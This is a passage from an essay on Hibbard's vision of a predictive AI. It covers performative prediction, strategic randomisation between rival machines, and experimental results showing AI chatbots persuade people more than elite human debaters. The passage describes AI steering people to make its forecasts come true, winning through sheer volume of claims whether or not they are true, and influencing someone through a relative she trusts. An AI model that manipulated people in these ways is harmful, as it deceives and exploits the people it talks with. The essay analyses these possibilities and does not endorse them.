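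The second forecaster is more accurate because she has made the world easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call this steering and distinguish it from learning. Either can produce a good Brier score. So even if Hibbard's machine were nearly always right about a country, its owners would still have to find out whether it had understood the people there or had made them more predictable.

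### Machines that predict each other

Unlike the pollster's voters, an opponent would try to prove the prediction wrong. Morgenstern illustrated this with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is on a train to Dover, pursued by Professor Moriarty, and can get off there or earlier, at Canterbury. Moriarty will catch him if they both get off at the same station. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But if Moriarty expects that, Holmes should go to Dover, and so on. Greater intelligence would let both men follow this reasoning further, but they could never finish it.

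Hibbard discussed the same problem for AI systems in his 2014 book, using a game called matching pennies. Two players each lay down a coin. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Hibbard had shown that when both players follow fixed rules, one with enough computing power to learn an accurate model of the other can win every time. He also ran experiments with simple programs that stored their opponent's past moves. After each game, the winner gained memory and the loser lost some. Under a wide range of settings, one program ended up with all the memory and the other never recovered.

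The weaker player can defend itself by tossing the coin, and will then win half of its games against any opponent, however intelligent. Hibbard included this defence in his design for an AI. If the AI's own model showed that it would lose whatever it did, the AI could infer that something was predicting it and start choosing some of its actions at random.

Holmes could therefore have escaped even a superintelligent Moriarty half the time by tossing a coin. A person who wanted to avoid being caught or outbid by Hibbard's machine could do the same, though few people make decisions this way. They would have to follow the coin even when that meant doing something unpleasant.

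Several machines of similar power would be much harder to predict than people are. Where their interests conflicted, as in war, bargaining or trade, each would have a reason to act at random, and none could know the others' moves in advance. MacIntyre lists strategy as a source of unpredictability, and in these conflicts it would remain however much the machines knew. It would disappear where their interests agreed. For example, two machines running the trains on either side of a border would both gain by being predictable.

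A single machine would face no such rivals. Hibbard expected one or a few machines to end up with nearly everyone. In his experiments one program took everything, but this gives his prediction limited support, because the programs were very simple and the contest stayed stable when random moves were more frequent.

### Talking people round

A machine that acts can also make its forecast come true by changing people, as when Omniscience promotes the bicycle it said would sell well. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term "performative power" for how much a platform can steer its users through its predictions.

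Hibbard's machine would rely mainly on conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI and skilled humans persuade people in written conversation. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes and rated the policy again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions, four of them former world champions. These debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

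The AI models moved people by about 13 points, compared with the control group. The human persuaders moved them less:

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

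AI also persuaded people to act. Participants who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than the control group did, while those who talked with a canvasser from a fundraising firm gave 6.6 pence more. But only £1 was at stake, and all the participants had volunteered for paid surveys, so they were probably more willing to listen than most people.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The number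 of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so the claims apparently did not need to be true.

None of this requires much knowledge of the listener. The policy experiments gave every model the same instruction, to persuade by giving information.

### What personal information adds

An earlier experiment measured the value of knowing the listener directly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, had 19 language models talk with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They tried three ways of tailoring the conversation to the person:

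- giving the model the person's starting opinion and own explanation of it
- training the model on earlier conversations, together with such opinions and nine facts about each person, such as age, gender and party
- using a second model, trained on the same kinds of information, to pick the reply most likely to persuade this person.

Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than 1 point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. A developer who wanted a more persuasive AI would therefore have gained much more from a better prompt or better training than from data about the listeners.

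These files contained far less than Hibbard had in mind. Digital twins made from demographic facts hardly did better than always guessing the most common answer, so nine facts about a woman give a model little information specific to her. The experiment cannot show what a machine could do after years of daily conversation with her. Such a machine might know that she distrusts statistics but always listens to her brother, and talk to him instead.

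An AI may also learn useful things about the listener during the conversation. In the 2025 experiments, talking with an AI changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message written by an AI. This could be because the AI can answer the person's own objections in a conversation, or because it can say more. Hackenburg and colleagues did not separate the two explanations.

Detailed knowledge could matter more for deciding whom to talk to, although a machine that can talk with every voter at once has little need to choose. A human campaign with 50 canvassers has to find the few thousand voters who might change their minds. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was largest among people who had disagreed most at the start, so a campaign could gain by choosing whom it talks to.

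On present evidence, influencing a population depends only slightly on knowing its members in detail. Hibbard's machine would not need to know in advance whom it could persuade, just as a swindler who writes to a thousand people does not.

Persuasion would not make individuals predictable either. Among participants who at first opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking with a person. A machine that announced that every opponent would come to support it would have been wrong about slightly more than half of them. Predicting the share who would, as a statistician does, would have been more accurate.

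The changes also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. To make a forecast for next year come true through persuasion, a machine would have to keep talking to people until then, and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations make a change of opinion last.
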